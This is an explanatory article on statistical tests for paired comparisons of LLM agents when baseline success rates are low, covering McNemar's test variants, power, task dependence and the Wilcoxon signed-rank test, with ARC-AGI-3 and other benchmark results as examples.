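# Statistical tests for paired comparisons of LLM agents when baseline success rates are low

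## Paired comparisons of two agents when most tasks are failed

In a paired comparison of two LLM agents, both agents attempt the same tasks, so every task yields a pair of results. An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) together with the software, or scaffold, that lets the model act over many steps, such as reading files, running programs, or making moves in a game. A task is one problem from a benchmark, and a run is one attempt by one agent at one task. Researchers mostly use paired comparisons to find out whether a new agent improves on an older or simpler one, the baseline. On a hard benchmark, the baseline may solve only a few per cent of the tasks. Both agents then fail most tasks, and the result of the comparison depends on the few that remain.

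The simplest result of a run is a pass or a fail. Because an agent may solve a task in one run and fail it in the next, some researchers run each task several times and record the share of runs that succeed. Some benchmarks also give partial credit. In each case, the success rate or mean score is an average over all tasks.

The same model under two different scaffolds counts as two agents for statistical purposes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes GPT-5.6 Sol under two scaffolds. The one that kept the model's earlier reasoning and condensed long conversations scored three times as high as the other.

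### Where low baselines come from

Low success rates usually come from new benchmarks, which are designed to test what current systems cannot do. ARC-AGI-3, for example, is a set of small turn-based games that players must solve without being told the rules or the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reported that people could solve every game, while four frontier models scored between 0.10% and 0.50% in March 2026. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize) reports similar scores for two newer models, 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7.

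Those last two figures are averages over 55 games and measure efficiency as well as success, so they don't show that GPT-5.5 is more than twice as good. For each completed level, the Foundation divides a human player's number of moves by the agent's and squares the result, so an agent that needs 100 moves where the human needed 10 earns 1% for that level. Later levels count for more, and in a five-level game the easy opening level counts for one fifteenth of the credit. The gap between the two models is 0.25 percentage points over 55 games, or about 14% of the credit for one game. An agent could earn about that much by finishing the opening levels of two five-level games in as many moves as the human player.

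The low baseline lasted about half a year. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and Claude Opus 5 at 30.16% in July, then GPT-6 at 99.95% in September. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100%, as reported in TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). According to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), it used a "provider adapter". The adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and can raise scores substantially. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the earlier GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% with the adapter.

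Smaller and cheaper models continue to have low baselines long after the strongest models have improved. In October and November 2026, ARC Prize listed Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.82%, Inkling 2 Small at 2.55% and Mercury 3 Preview at 0.17%. A good scaffold can raise scores even for smaller models. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, compressed an open-source model to run offline on a single graphics card and scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 competition.

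Ablations can also produce low baselines. In an ablation, researchers remove one component of an agent to see how much it contributed, and the remaining agent may hardly work. The ARC Prize Foundation reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on a variant of the game TR87 without a purpose-built scaffold and 97.1% with one. On the game BP35, it scored 0.0% with or without a scaffold, so that result doesn't distinguish the two agents.

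### Eighty tasks, eight disagreements

In an invented example, two agents each attempt 80 tasks once, and each attempt passes or fails.

| | New agent solves | New agent fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline solves | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Baseline fails | 7 | 69 | 76 |
| Total | 10 | 70 | 80 |

The baseline solves 4 of 80 tasks (5%), and the new agent solves 10 (12.5%). The absolute gain is 7.5 percentage points. The relative gain is 150%, which makes the same improvement seem much larger.

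Statisticians call a task that exactly one of the agents solves a discordant pair, and a task that both solve or both fail a concordant pair. There are 8 discordant pairs here and 72 concordant ones. Only the discordant pairs produce the difference between the two rates:

(3 + 7)/80 − (3 + 1)/80 = (7 − 1)/80 = 7.5 percentage points.

The three tasks that both agents solve cancel out, and the 69 that both fail affect the gain only by adding to the total of 80. If the benchmark had another 80 tasks that neither agent could solve, the gain would shrink to 3.75 points, but the evidence on which agent is better would still be seven tasks against one. A benchmark can therefore have many tasks but provide very little information about a particular pair of agents.

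### Null hypothesis, p-value and power

A significance test helps assess whether a split of seven to one could be luck. It starts from a null hypothesis, the assumption that there is no real difference. Here that means the two agents have the same true success rate, so a discordant task is equally likely to favour either one. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as lopsided as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. It is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

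The type I error rate is how often a test yields a significant result when the agents are equally good. With a significance threshold of 0.05, it should be at most 5%. Power is the probability that a test detects a real difference of a given size. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference that a design detects with a stated power, usually 80%.

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) illustrates power with an imaginary poll in which 65% of all people prefer one chatbot to another. More than 80% of polls of 100 people would show a significant preference, but only about 30% of polls of 25 people would. Each discordant task is like a person in the poll because it counts as one vote for one agent. The running example has eight discordant tasks.

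### What pairing adds

Many readers of a results table would compare 5% with 12.5% as if the two agents had attempted different sets of 80 tasks. The usual test for such a comparison is a z-test, which divides the difference by its standard error, a measure of how much the difference would vary from one sample to another. The standard error here is 4.4 percentage points, so z = 7.5/4.4 ≈ 1.7 and the p-value is about 0.09, which is not significant at the usual 0.05 level.

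But the agents attempted the same tasks, and this calculation ignores the fact. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the correction for language-model evaluations. With separate samples, the variance of the difference (the square of its standard error) is the sum of the two agents' variances divided by the number of tasks. With shared tasks, the analyst also subtracts twice the covariance, which measures how far the agents succeed and fail together:

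Var(difference) = [Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)] / n.

The variances in the example are 0.0475 for the baseline and 0.1094 for the new agent. The covariance is the share of tasks that both solve minus the product of the two success rates, 3/80 − 0.05 × 0.125 ≈ 0.031. Subtracting twice the covariance from the sum of the variances reduces it from 0.157 to 0.094, and the standard error falls from 4.4 to 3.4 percentage points. This reduction comes entirely from the three tasks that both agents solve. If the agents' successes were independent, the expected overlap would be half a task.

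The two success rates do not determine how large the saving is. The same 5% and 12.5% are compatible with quite different tables:

| Both solve | Only baseline solves | Only new agent solves | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 10 | 4.6 points |
| 3 | 1 | 7 | 3.4 points |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 2.9 points |

The case for the new agent is much stronger when it solves everything the baseline solves plus six more tasks than when it gains ten tasks and loses four. A reader who has only the two published percentages cannot tell these cases apart. Miller therefore recommends reporting the paired differences, their standard errors and the correlation between the models' scores. For agents with low success rates, a list of the tasks each one solved would be even more useful, and publishing it would take almost no effort.

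Low rates also limit how much pairing can help. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the upper bound on the correlation between two pass-or-fail outcomes with unequal success rates. For rates of 5% and 12.5%, the bound is 0.61, and the correlation in the running example is 0.43. Across 40 pairs of models on a public question-answering leaderboard, Kotawala found that the formula for separate samples required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired formula. The corresponding ratio for the 80 tasks is about 1.7, so pairing still considerably reduces the number of long agent runs needed.

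The z-test also relies on a normal approximation, which is doubtful with so few successes, and pairing alone does not fix this. McNemar's test, the standard choice for such a table, uses the discordant pairs directly, and its different versions give p-values from about 0.03 to 0.08 here.

### These tasks, or tasks like them

Before choosing a test, a researcher has to decide which question to ask. It could be whether the new agent is better on these exact 80 tasks, or on the kind of task they came from.

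If the question concerns only the runs already made on these tasks, there is nothing to test, because the new agent solved six more. Kotawala likewise argues that the gap between two models on a set of prompts is a fixed quantity unless the prompts are a sample from a larger population. Chance matters if the researcher wants to know how the agents would do in new runs on the same tasks, since an agent that solved a task once may fail it next time.

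Miller's framework separates the two sources of chance. It treats an agent's score on a task as the agent's average score over all possible runs of that task, plus random noise from the particular run. The averages differ from task to task, so a different set of tasks would change the result. Rerunning the same tasks would also change it, because of the noise.

At a low baseline, one run per task is not enough to tell which source of uncertainty dominates. A baseline that solves 4 of 80 tasks might solve those four every time and the other 76 never, or it might have a 5% chance on every task. One run per task could produce the same results table in both cases. Repeating the experiment on the same tasks would give exactly 5% again in the first case, but could easily give 1% or 9% in the second. If the researcher drew 80 new tasks of the same kind, the uncertainty would be equally large in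 both cases. Extra runs on the original tasks therefore greatly reduce uncertainty about performance on those tasks, but sometimes hardly reduce it for the wider population of tasks.

Most claims about agents concern a population of tasks. The claim that a new scaffold makes a model better at fixing software, for example, is about bugs in general, not 80 particular ones. But benchmark tasks are seldom a random sample of any population. Miller acknowledges this and describes the population as hypothetical, infinite and unseen. Treating the tasks as a random sample is a useful assumption, but a p-value does not test it.

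In ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation deliberately made the private games harder than the public ones and gave them different mechanics, so a significant gain on the public games would not justify a conclusion about the private ones. The Foundation also hired researchers to build scaffolds around three public games and then tried those scaffolds on the rest of the public set. Results differed sharply between games, as they did between TR87 and BP35. An average over such games depends heavily on how many of each kind the benchmark includes.

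Tasks can also be related. Miller notes that questions about the same passage of text are not independent evidence, and correcting for this tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension benchmark. Coding tasks from the same software project may have the same problem. If five of the seven tasks that only the new agent solves came from one project, the evidence would be closer to three independent successes than to seven.

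### What different kinds of evidence can settle

Much of what is known about these tests comes from calculation. Given a table of true probabilities, one can compute how often a test will give a false alarm or miss a real gain, either exactly or by simulating thousands of benchmarks. These results are only as reliable as their assumptions. Calculation cannot show whether real tasks are independent, or whether an agent that solves 5% of tasks has a 5% chance on each one or always solves the same few.

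To measure the noise directly, researchers have to run the same agents on the same tasks many times. The results cover only the agents and benchmarks they test, and the experiments can be expensive. ARC Prize lists costs of about $17,000 to $50,000 for each evaluation of GPT-6 Astra on its semi-private games.

Card and colleagues collected accuracy comparisons from papers on language-understanding benchmarks and found that most of the papers reported no significance test on the test set. They estimated that only 46% of the reported improvements came from comparisons with adequate power. The estimate is rough because the papers seldom gave paired results, so they had to predict how often the models agreed. It also concerns models with accuracies mostly above 90%, where shared successes far outnumber disagreements, rather than agents that fail nearly every task.

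## McNemar's test for pass or fail outcomes

McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar published in 1947, compares two agents using only the discordant tasks, those that exactly one agent solves. Suppose the baseline solves a task with probability p, the new agent solves it with probability q, and the two runs are independent. The chance that only the new agent succeeds is q(1 − p), and the chance that only the baseline succeeds is p(1 − q). These chances differ by q − p, so if the agents are equally good at the task, a disagreement is equally likely to favor either one. This holds even for a task that both agents almost always fail, although such a task will rarely produce a disagreement.

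Two agents can also be good at different tasks and have the same average success rate. If the tasks are sampled at random, each discordant task is still equally likely to favour either agent.

The running example has eight discordant tasks, so under the null hypothesis there are 2⁸ = 256 equally likely sequences of wins. The baseline wins no tasks in one of these sequences and exactly one task in eight of them, so the chance that it wins at most one is 9/256, or 3.5%. A two-sided test also includes results at least as lopsided in the baseline's favour, so the p-value is 18/256 = 0.070.

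### Five versions of the test

That calculation is the exact conditional version of the test, usually called the exact test. It is conditional because it treats the number of discordant tasks as fixed. The other versions compute the p-value from the same coin flips in different ways. In the table, b is the larger of the two discordant counts (7 here), c is the smaller (1), and P(x) is the probability of x heads in b + c fair coin flips.

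| Version | Formula | p-value for 7 against 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Asymptotic | z = (b − c) / √(b + c) | 0.034 |
| Continuity-corrected | z = (b − c − 1) / √(b + c) | 0.077 |
| Exact conditional | 2 × [P(0) + … + P(c)] | 0.070 |
| Mid-p | exact p-value − P(c) | 0.039 |
| Exact unconditional | a maximum over all rates of disagreement | 0.037 |

McNemar's original test is the asymptotic version. Each coin flip changes the difference b − c by +1 or −1, so after eight flips the difference has a standard deviation of √8 ≈ 2.83. The observed difference is 6, which gives z = 2.12. Many programs report z² as a chi-squared statistic, with the same p-value.

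A normal curve is continuous, but the difference between wins and losses in eight flips changes in steps of two, so the continuity correction subtracts half a step from the difference. This reduces z to 1.77 and brings the p-value close to the exact one. Mid-p starts from the exact calculation but counts only half the probability of the observed result. Here that removes 8/256 across the two tails, reducing the p-value from 18/256 to 10/256. If wins and losses are equal, the mid-p value is 1 − P(c)/2.

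With 7 against 1, the result is significant at the 5% level under three versions of the test and not under the other two. A researcher may choose a version without noticing. Fay (2020), in *Exact McNemar's Test and Matching Confidence Intervals*, runs the standard function in the statistics language R on an invented split of 9 against 2. By default, the function applies the continuity correction and gives p = 0.070. With the correction switched off, it gives 0.035, and the exact test gives 0.065. Fay also proves that the usual ways of making the exact test two-sided all give the same p-value, because a fair coin is symmetric. The name "exact McNemar test" therefore identifies the method precisely, which "McNemar's test" alone does not.

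The asymptotic and exact tests give closer p-values as the number of discordant tasks grows, but the p-values can still fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold. Kotawala found a difference of 0.46 percentage points between two language models on 10,042 questions, which was significant by the asymptotic test (p = 0.049) but not by the exact test (p = 0.054). Which side of 0.05 that result falls on matters little, but with eight discordant tasks, the p-values differ by a factor of two.

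### The fewest disagreements that can be significant

When all the discordant tasks favour the same agent, the p-values depend only on how many there are:

| Split | Exact | Mid-p | Asymptotic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 against 0 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.083 |
| 4 against 0 | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0.046 |
| 5 against 0 | 0.063 | 0.031 | 0.025 |
| 6 against 0 | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.014 |

A significant result at the 5% level requires at least six discordant tasks under the exact test, five under mid-p and four under the asymptotic test. If two agents disagree on only five tasks, the exact test cannot give a significant result, however large the real difference is, and this can easily happen when the baseline success rate is low. Even if the baseline solves nothing, the new agent must solve at least six tasks, or 7.5% of an 80-task benchmark, for the exact test to give a significant result.

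The new agent needs more wins to reach significance if it also loses some discordant tasks. With one loss, it needs eight wins by the exact test and seven by either mid-p or the asymptotic test. With two losses, it needs ten by the exact test and nine by the other two. The running example is therefore one task short of significance by the exact test.

*A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) compared an audio language model with human listeners as judges of whether a recording had a fault, in 48 conditions with at most eight recordings each. Confidence intervals that ignored the pairing suggested a difference in seven conditions. Only two of these were significant by the exact McNemar test, and in both the humans caught a fault in all eight recordings and the model in none. In three of the other five, the judges disagreed on only five recordings,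 and all five disagreements favoured the same judge. This gives an exact p-value of 0.063, while mid-p would have been 0.031. The paper reasonably treats these conditions as underpowered and does not conclude that the judges were equally good.

### What the concordant tasks contribute

The exact test works poorly with small counts because few p-values are possible. With eight discordant tasks, a split of 8 against 0 gives a p-value of 0.008, 7 against 1 gives 0.070, and 6 against 2 gives 0.289. At a significance threshold of 0.05, only the 8–0 splits are significant, so the true error rate for eight discordant tasks is 0.8%.

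The exact unconditional test reduces this problem by no longer treating the number of discordant tasks as fixed. The two agents might have disagreed on five tasks, or on twelve. The test assumes that each of the 80 tasks has the same unknown probability π of being discordant, and proceeds as follows:

1. List every possible table of 80 results in which z is at least as far from zero as the observed 2.12.
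2. For a given π, add up the probabilities of those tables, with each disagreement a fair coin flip.
3. Repeat for every π between 0 and 1, and take the largest total as the p-value.

The probability of a significant result is 7.0% with eight coin flips but only 1.6% with seven, because a 6 to 1 split has z = 1.89 and falls short of significance. With ten flips it is 2.1%. The average over the possible numbers of disagreements is therefore below 7.0%. It is 3.4% when π is 10%, as in the example.

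The reported p-value is slightly higher, about 0.037, because the maximum occurs where the agents would disagree on nearly every task. That worst case is an odd one to guard against, since the agents had the same outcome on 72 of the 80 tasks. *paired.exact.test* (Calhoun, 2024) describes an R function that can restrict the search to plausible values of π, but this adds a small amount to the p-value. Calhoun prefers another way of ranking the tables, which is often more powerful but takes much longer to compute.

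The 72 concordant tasks only provide information about how many disagreements to expect. Adding another 80 tasks that neither agent can solve would barely change the unconditional p-value and would not change the conditional ones.

### False alarms in 9,595 scenarios

*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013), a paper from medical statistics, is the most thorough comparison of the five versions. Its first example is a study of 21 children whose airways were tested before and after a stem cell transplant. Seven children developed an abnormality and one lost it. These counts are the same as in the running example, so the first four p-values are the same too. The unconditional p-value differs, at 0.035, because it also depends on the total number of pairs.

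Fagerland and colleagues calculated how often each version of the test gives a false alarm in 9,595 scenarios where the two success rates were equal. The scenarios combined 19 sample sizes from 10 to 100 pairs, 101 success rates from 0% to 100%, and five degrees of association between the paired outcomes. For each scenario, they added up the probabilities of all possible tables that would be significant at the 5% level. This method, called complete enumeration, has no simulation error.

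| Version | Mean type I error rate, all scenarios | Mean, 65 to 100 pairs | Highest | Scenarios above 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymptotic | 4.3% | 4.8% | 5.37% | 29% |
| Continuity-corrected | 1.9% | 2.5% | 3.57% | none |
| Exact conditional | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.67% | none |
| Mid-p | 3.5% | 4.2% | 4.95% | none |
| Exact unconditional | 3.7% | 4.2% | 4.95% | none |

The asymptotic test's type I error rate often exceeded 5%, but never by much. It did so in 4% of scenarios with 10 to 30 pairs and 52% of those with 65 to 100. These results give little reason to follow the traditional advice of switching from the asymptotic to the exact test when the sample is small. The mid-p test's error rate stayed below 5% in every scenario, although theory does not guarantee this.

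A test with a false alarm rate far below 5% also misses more real differences. For a true difference of 25 percentage points, Fagerland and colleagues found that reaching 80% power required an average of 43 pairs with mid-p and 49 with the exact test. They warn against planning studies from these averages because the required number varies greatly with the success rates. They recommend mid-p or the exact unconditional test for any situation, and the asymptotic test for researchers who can accept small but frequent violations of the 5% level. They advise against ever using the exact conditional and continuity-corrected tests.

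Success rates near 0% or 100% are more common in this grid than in medical practice, so Fagerland and colleagues expect average error rates closer to 5% in typical studies. But low success rates are normal on hard agent benchmarks, and they make all the tests more conservative. In some of these cases, the unconditional test's error rate stays closer to 5% than the mid-p test's does.

For two equally good agents with a 10% chance of disagreeing on each of 80 tasks, the same kind of calculation gives false alarm rates of 1.8% for the exact test, 3.8% for mid-p and 4.5% for the asymptotic test. If the chance of disagreement is 4%, or about three tasks per benchmark, the rates fall to 0.3%, 1.0% and 3.3%. A researcher who uses the exact test in the second case is in effect applying a much stricter threshold than 5%, probably without knowing it.

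### The case for the exact test

Many language-model papers still use the versions that Fagerland and colleagues reject. The p-values in *Medical Specialty Prediction from Bangla Patient Narratives* (2026) match the exact test for two models that disagreed on 23 cases, and the continuity-corrected test for three pairs of models that each had at least 67 disagreements. The continuity correction approximates the exact test, so switching to it for larger counts saves some computation but is still conservative. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) uses the asymptotic test, which it describes as typically sound with 25 or more discordant pairs.

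Other papers use only one version of the test. *LLMAdBench* (2026) gives only the continuity-corrected formula, while *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) and *FutureBench* (2026) used exact tests. *FutureBench* compared prompts on 902 items, and one change of prompt gave p-values below 0.001 for all five models, so the choice of version made no practical difference in that case. An older paper on text classification, *Large-scale online semantic indexing of biomedical articles*, did follow Fagerland and colleagues and used the mid-p version when there were fewer than 20 discordant pairs.

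Biologists seem to have been no more careful. In *Effective use of the McNemar test* (2020), Smith et al. surveyed published uses of the test and found that researchers rarely specified which version they used or chose the most appropriate one.

There is still a serious argument for the exact test. StatsDirect's *Mid P* explains that exact methods keep the maximum error rate below the chosen level, while mid-p methods aim to bring the average error rate close to it. The exact test's guarantee holds for any number of tasks and any success rates, whereas the excellent record of mid-p covers only a finite grid of scenarios. StatsDirect's manual page *McNemar Chi-square and Exact test for Matched Pairs* tells users to rely on the exact test and treats the asymptotic test as only of interest.

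The two sides also differ on what the error rate should average over. If two equally good agents disagree on exactly five tasks, all five will favour the same agent 6.25% of the time, and mid-p will be significant each time. With exactly eight disagreements, the false alarm rate for mid-p is 7.0%. With four, the rate for the asymptotic test is 12.5%. The overall rates stay near or below 5% because the rates for other numbers of disagreements are much lower. Analysts therefore have a good reason to use the exact test if they want the 5% limit to hold for the number of disagreements they actually observed.

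In a benchmark comparison, the number of tasks the agents disagree on is left to chance, as is the split of those disagreements between them, so it makes sense to average over that number. For a single planned comparison between two agents, mid-p is the better default. The exact unconditional test also guarantees control of the false positive rate. In 2013 it was available only in the commercial program StatXact, but free R code now exists in Calhoun's function and in *McNemar exact unconditional test paired 2x2*.

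Guaranteed control of false positives matters more when researchers test many pairs of agents at once. Standard corrections for multiple comparisons assume that, under the null hypothesis, the probability of a p-value at or below any threshold is no greater than that threshold. Exact p-values meet this condition but mid-p values don't, so *On Benjamini-Hochberg procedure applied to mid p-values* (2019) derives extra conditions under which the Benjamini-Hochberg correction stays conservative with mid-p values.

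Correcting for multiple comparisons can also affect significance more than the choice between the exact and mid-p versions of the test. In *Medical Specialty Prediction from Bangla Patient Narratives*, two models disagreed on 23 of 546 cases, split 17 to 6. The exact p-value was 0.035, and a correction for four comparisons raised it to 0.104. The mid-p value would have been 0.023 before correction and 0.068 after it. With either version, the corrected result is not significant at the 0.05 level.

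Researchers should choose a version of the test before seeing the results and publish the two discordant counts. Readers can compute the conditional p-values from these counts, and the unconditional one if they also have the total number of tasks. In the running example, the counts of 7 and 1 are more informative than any of the five p-values. If a claim of improvement depends on which version the researcher picked, the evidence for it is weak.

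### Detecting a degraded model

McNemar's test can also detect small drops in accuracy. Companies often compress language models by storing their numbers at lower precision, which makes the models cheaper to run but may make them less accurate. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for deciding whether such a drop is real. It uses a one-sided exact test because only losses matter for this purpose. When accuracy does drop, the one-sided p-value is half the two-sided one.

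One study tested compressed versions of four models from the Llama and Mistral families on six benchmarks with 25,282 questions in total. For the largest model, it excluded one benchmark because of a scoring problem, leaving 20,282 questions.

Comparisons in which there should have been no real difference also fit the coin-flip model very well. When the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model was run twice with identical settings, small rounding errors led to different results on 331 questions, of which the first run won 163 and the second 168. Changing the hardware or the software produced more disagreements, up to 2.8% of all questions, but again no significant loss.

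| Compressed model | Questions only the original solved | Questions only the compressed version solved | Drop in accuracy | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, 4-bit weights | 1,816 | 1,378 | 1.73 points | below 0.0001 |
| Llama 8B, 8-bit memory of earlier text | 1,241 | 1,042 | 0.79 points | 0.00002 |
| Llama 8B, 8-bit floating point (FP8) | 1,095 | 1,106 | none | 0.60 |
| Llama 70B, 8-bit memory of earlier text | 453 | 395 | 0.29 points | 0.025 |

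The second and third rows have nearly the same number of disagreements, about 9% of all questions. In one row the compressed model lost clearly more often than it won, and in the other its wins and losses were almost equal. The disagreement rate is therefore a poor measure of whether one model is worse than the other.

The result in the last row is weaker than the others, although Kübler and colleagues emphasize it as evidence that their method can detect a drop of only 0.3%. Its two-sided p-value is 0.050, and the experiment covered 13 compressed models. If 13 independent comparisons involved no real loss, there would be about a 28% chance that at least one would have a one-sided p-value of 0.025 or lower. The evidence for the 0.79-point drop is much more convincing.

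Pooling all the questions can hide a loss on one benchmark, so the framework adds a test based on the benchmark with the most significant drop and another that combines the p-values of all the benchmarks. For example, one 8-bit version of the smaller Llama model lost 577 discordant pairs and won 549 over all the questions, for a pooled p-value of 0.21. On a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, it lost 17 and won 4, and both additional tests gave p-values of about 0.013. Flagging a model whenever any of the three tests is significant at the 5% level raises the false alarm rate, which could be as high as 15%, though it was lower in the simulations.

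A one-sided test would reduce the exact p-value in the running example from 0.070 to 0.035, but it is legitimate only if the researchers chose it in advance and would have treated a loss by the new agent the same as no difference. Few people who build a new agent would meet the second condition, because most would care if it were worse.

Kübler and colleagues also recommend removing questions on which the models are unlikely to disagree, because these questions cost money to run and add almost no evidence. They ran the original model ten times on a benchmark of 12,032 questions and removed those on which its result never changed. This nearly halved the benchmark but kept 2,116 of the 2,472 disagreements between the original and 4-bit models.

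The same procedure would backfire at a low baseline because it would remove the tasks that the baseline always fails, where a better agent has the most to gain. In the running example, the baseline failed seven of the eight discordant tasks. Researchers could safely drop a task only if they had good reason to think that neither agent could solve it.

### Independent tasks, one outcome each

All versions of McNemar's test assume that the tasks are independent, and treating related tasks as independent can change the p-value far more than the choice of version does. If five of the new agent's seven wins came from one software project and we counted them as a single win, the split would be 3 to 1, with an exact p-value of 0.63.

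The problem also affects large benchmarks. Kotawala compared neighbouring models in the top ten of a leaderboard based on 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. Treating the questions as independent, Kotawala found that the benchmark was too small to reliably detect four of the nine gaps. Allowing for the grouping of questions by subject raised that number to six. For the models in fourth and fifth place, it raised the required number of questions from 432 to 13,621, because a few subjects accounted for most of the difference.

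Smaller units of analysis are more likely to be dependent. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) compared two language models on Yiddish by applying the exact test to single tokens, which are words or parts of words. Tokens from the same sentence share a context, so a model that gets one wrong may be more likely to get others wrong. The test is exact only if the tokens are independent, so its p-values may be too small. An agent benchmark has the same problem if researchers score each step of a long task as a separate pair.

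The test also needs a single outcome for each agent on each task, so repeated runs of a task should not be counted as new pairs. Kübler and colleagues show why with a model that gives the same answer every time. Three identical repetitions of the running example would turn 7 against 1 into 21 against 3, and the exact p-value would fall from 0.070 to 0.0003, although the repetitions would add no information about other tasks and the number of independent tasks would still be 80. Kübler and colleagues instead average the runs of each task, which gives each agent a score between 0 and 1 on every task. Those averages need a different test because McNemar's test uses only the direction of a difference, not its size.

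## The Wilcoxon signed-rank test for skewed per-task scores

McNemar's test ignores the size of a difference, so scores more detailed than pass or fail need another test. Partial credit and averages over repeated runs give scores between 0 and 1, while costs and step counts have no natural upper limit. In each case, subtracting the baseline's score from the new agent's gives one difference per task.

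When the baseline success rate is low, both agents score zero on most tasks, so most differences in score are exactly zero and a few are large. The two agents' costs on a task are rarely equal, but costs are often skewed because an agent that gets stuck can spend many times the usual amount. The paired t-test divides the mean difference by its standard error and treats the result as roughly normal, which seems doubtful for such data. Many researchers instead use the signed-rank test, which Frank Wilcoxon published in 1945. It uses the sizes of the differences only through their ranks.

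### Ranks in place of sizes

Suppose the 80-task benchmark in the running example graded each solved task by efficiency, as ARC-AGI-3 does, and gave nothing for a failure. Suppose also that the two agents earned equal credit on the three tasks they both solved. The differences on those three tasks and on the 69 that both failed are then zero, which leaves the eight discordant tasks:

| Task | Baseline | New agent | Difference | Rank by absolute size |
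|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.05 | +0.05 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0.10 | +0.10 | 2 |
| C | 0.20 | 0 | −0.20 | 3 |
| D | 0 | 0.30 | +0.30 | 4 |
| E | 0 | 0.45 | +0.45 | 5 |
| F | 0 | 0.60 | +0.60 | 6 |
| G | 0 | 0.80 | +0.80 | 7 |
| H | 0 | 1.00 | +1.00 | 8 |

The test then has three steps:

1. Rank the non-zero differences by absolute size, from the smallest to the largest.
2. Add up the ranks of the gains (33 here) and of the losses (3 here).
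3. Work out how often a loss total this small would occur if each rank were equally likely to belong to a gain or a loss.

Eight ranks can have 2⁸ = 256 combinations of signs. In five of them, the ranks of the losses add up to 3 or less: no losses, a single loss with rank 1, 2 or 3, or two losses with ranks 1 and 2. The one-sided p-value is 5/256, and the two-sided p-value is 10/256 = 0.039.

The exact McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.070 for the same seven wins and one loss. The Wilcoxon p-value is lower because the loss was small. It would have been 0.016 if the loss had been the smallest of the eight differences in absolute value, and 0.195 if it had been the largest.

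### What symmetry requires

Step 3 assumes that, under the null hypothesis, the distribution of differences is symmetric about zero, so a difference of +0.30 is as likely as one of −0.30. This holds if both agents have the same chance of getting each score on each task, because swapping their names would not change the distribution of differences. It may not hold if the agents only have the same average score.

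If the new agent gains 0.05 on eight of ten tasks and loses 0.60 on the other two, its mean difference is −0.08, but the ranks favour it. The eight small differences are tied, so each gets the average of ranks 1 to 8, which is 4.5. The two large ones each get 9.5. The rank sum is therefore 36 for the gains and 19 for the losses.

Neither the Wilcoxon test nor the t-test gives a significant result with ten tasks. With 100 tasks in the same proportions, the Wilcoxon test significantly favours the new agent (p = 0.009), while the t-test significantly favours the baseline (p = 0.003).

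This can also happen with success rates. Suppose each agent attempts the 80 tasks ten times. The baseline solves the same four tasks every time and nothing else. The new agent solves 24 other tasks once, five tasks twice and two tasks three times, which is about what a 5% chance on every task would produce. Each agent succeeds in 40 of its 800 runs, a rate of 5%. But the rank sums are 496 for the new agent and 134 for the baseline, and the p-value is 0.002.

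The test correctly detected that the differences are not symmetric, but it would be wrong to report this as a higher success rate. The discrepancy arises because ranking compresses large differences. A drop from ten successes to none changes the success rate ten times as much as a gain of one success, but its rank here is only 2.7 times as high.

Urbano (2026), in *Stop Using the Wilcoxon Test*, measured how serious this problem can be in information retrieval, where researchers compare search systems on a shared set of queries. Urbano first calculated the skewness, a measure of asymmetry that is zero for a symmetric distribution, of the differences between 53,703 pairs of real systems. Urbano then drew 100,000 samples from artificial distributions with a mean of zero and varying skewness, and counted how often each test gave a significant result at the 5% level.

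| Skewness | Percentile among real pairs | t-test, 50 queries | Wilcoxon, 50 queries | t-test, 500 queries | Wilcoxon, 500 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50th | 5.2% | 6.1% | 5.1% | 15.6% |
| 1 | 75th | 5.4% | 9.2% | 5.1% | 45.2% |
| 3 | 99th | 7.5% | 31.6% | 5.4% | 99.2% |
| 5 | 99.9th | 9.8% | 49.3% | 5.8% | 100% |

A larger sample reduces the problem for the t-test, because the distribution of the mean becomes closer to normal, but makes it worse for the Wilcoxon test, which becomes more sensitive to asymmetry. Heavy tails did little harm when the distribution was symmetric. With 50 queries, both tests had error rates between 4.5% and 5.0%, however heavy the tails.

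The percentiles may overstate the danger for equally good systems, because real pairs often differ in quality, and a real difference between bounded scores can itself cause skewness. But agents with low success rates can produce much more skewness than most search systems do. In the example with ten runs per task, the skewness is −3.5.

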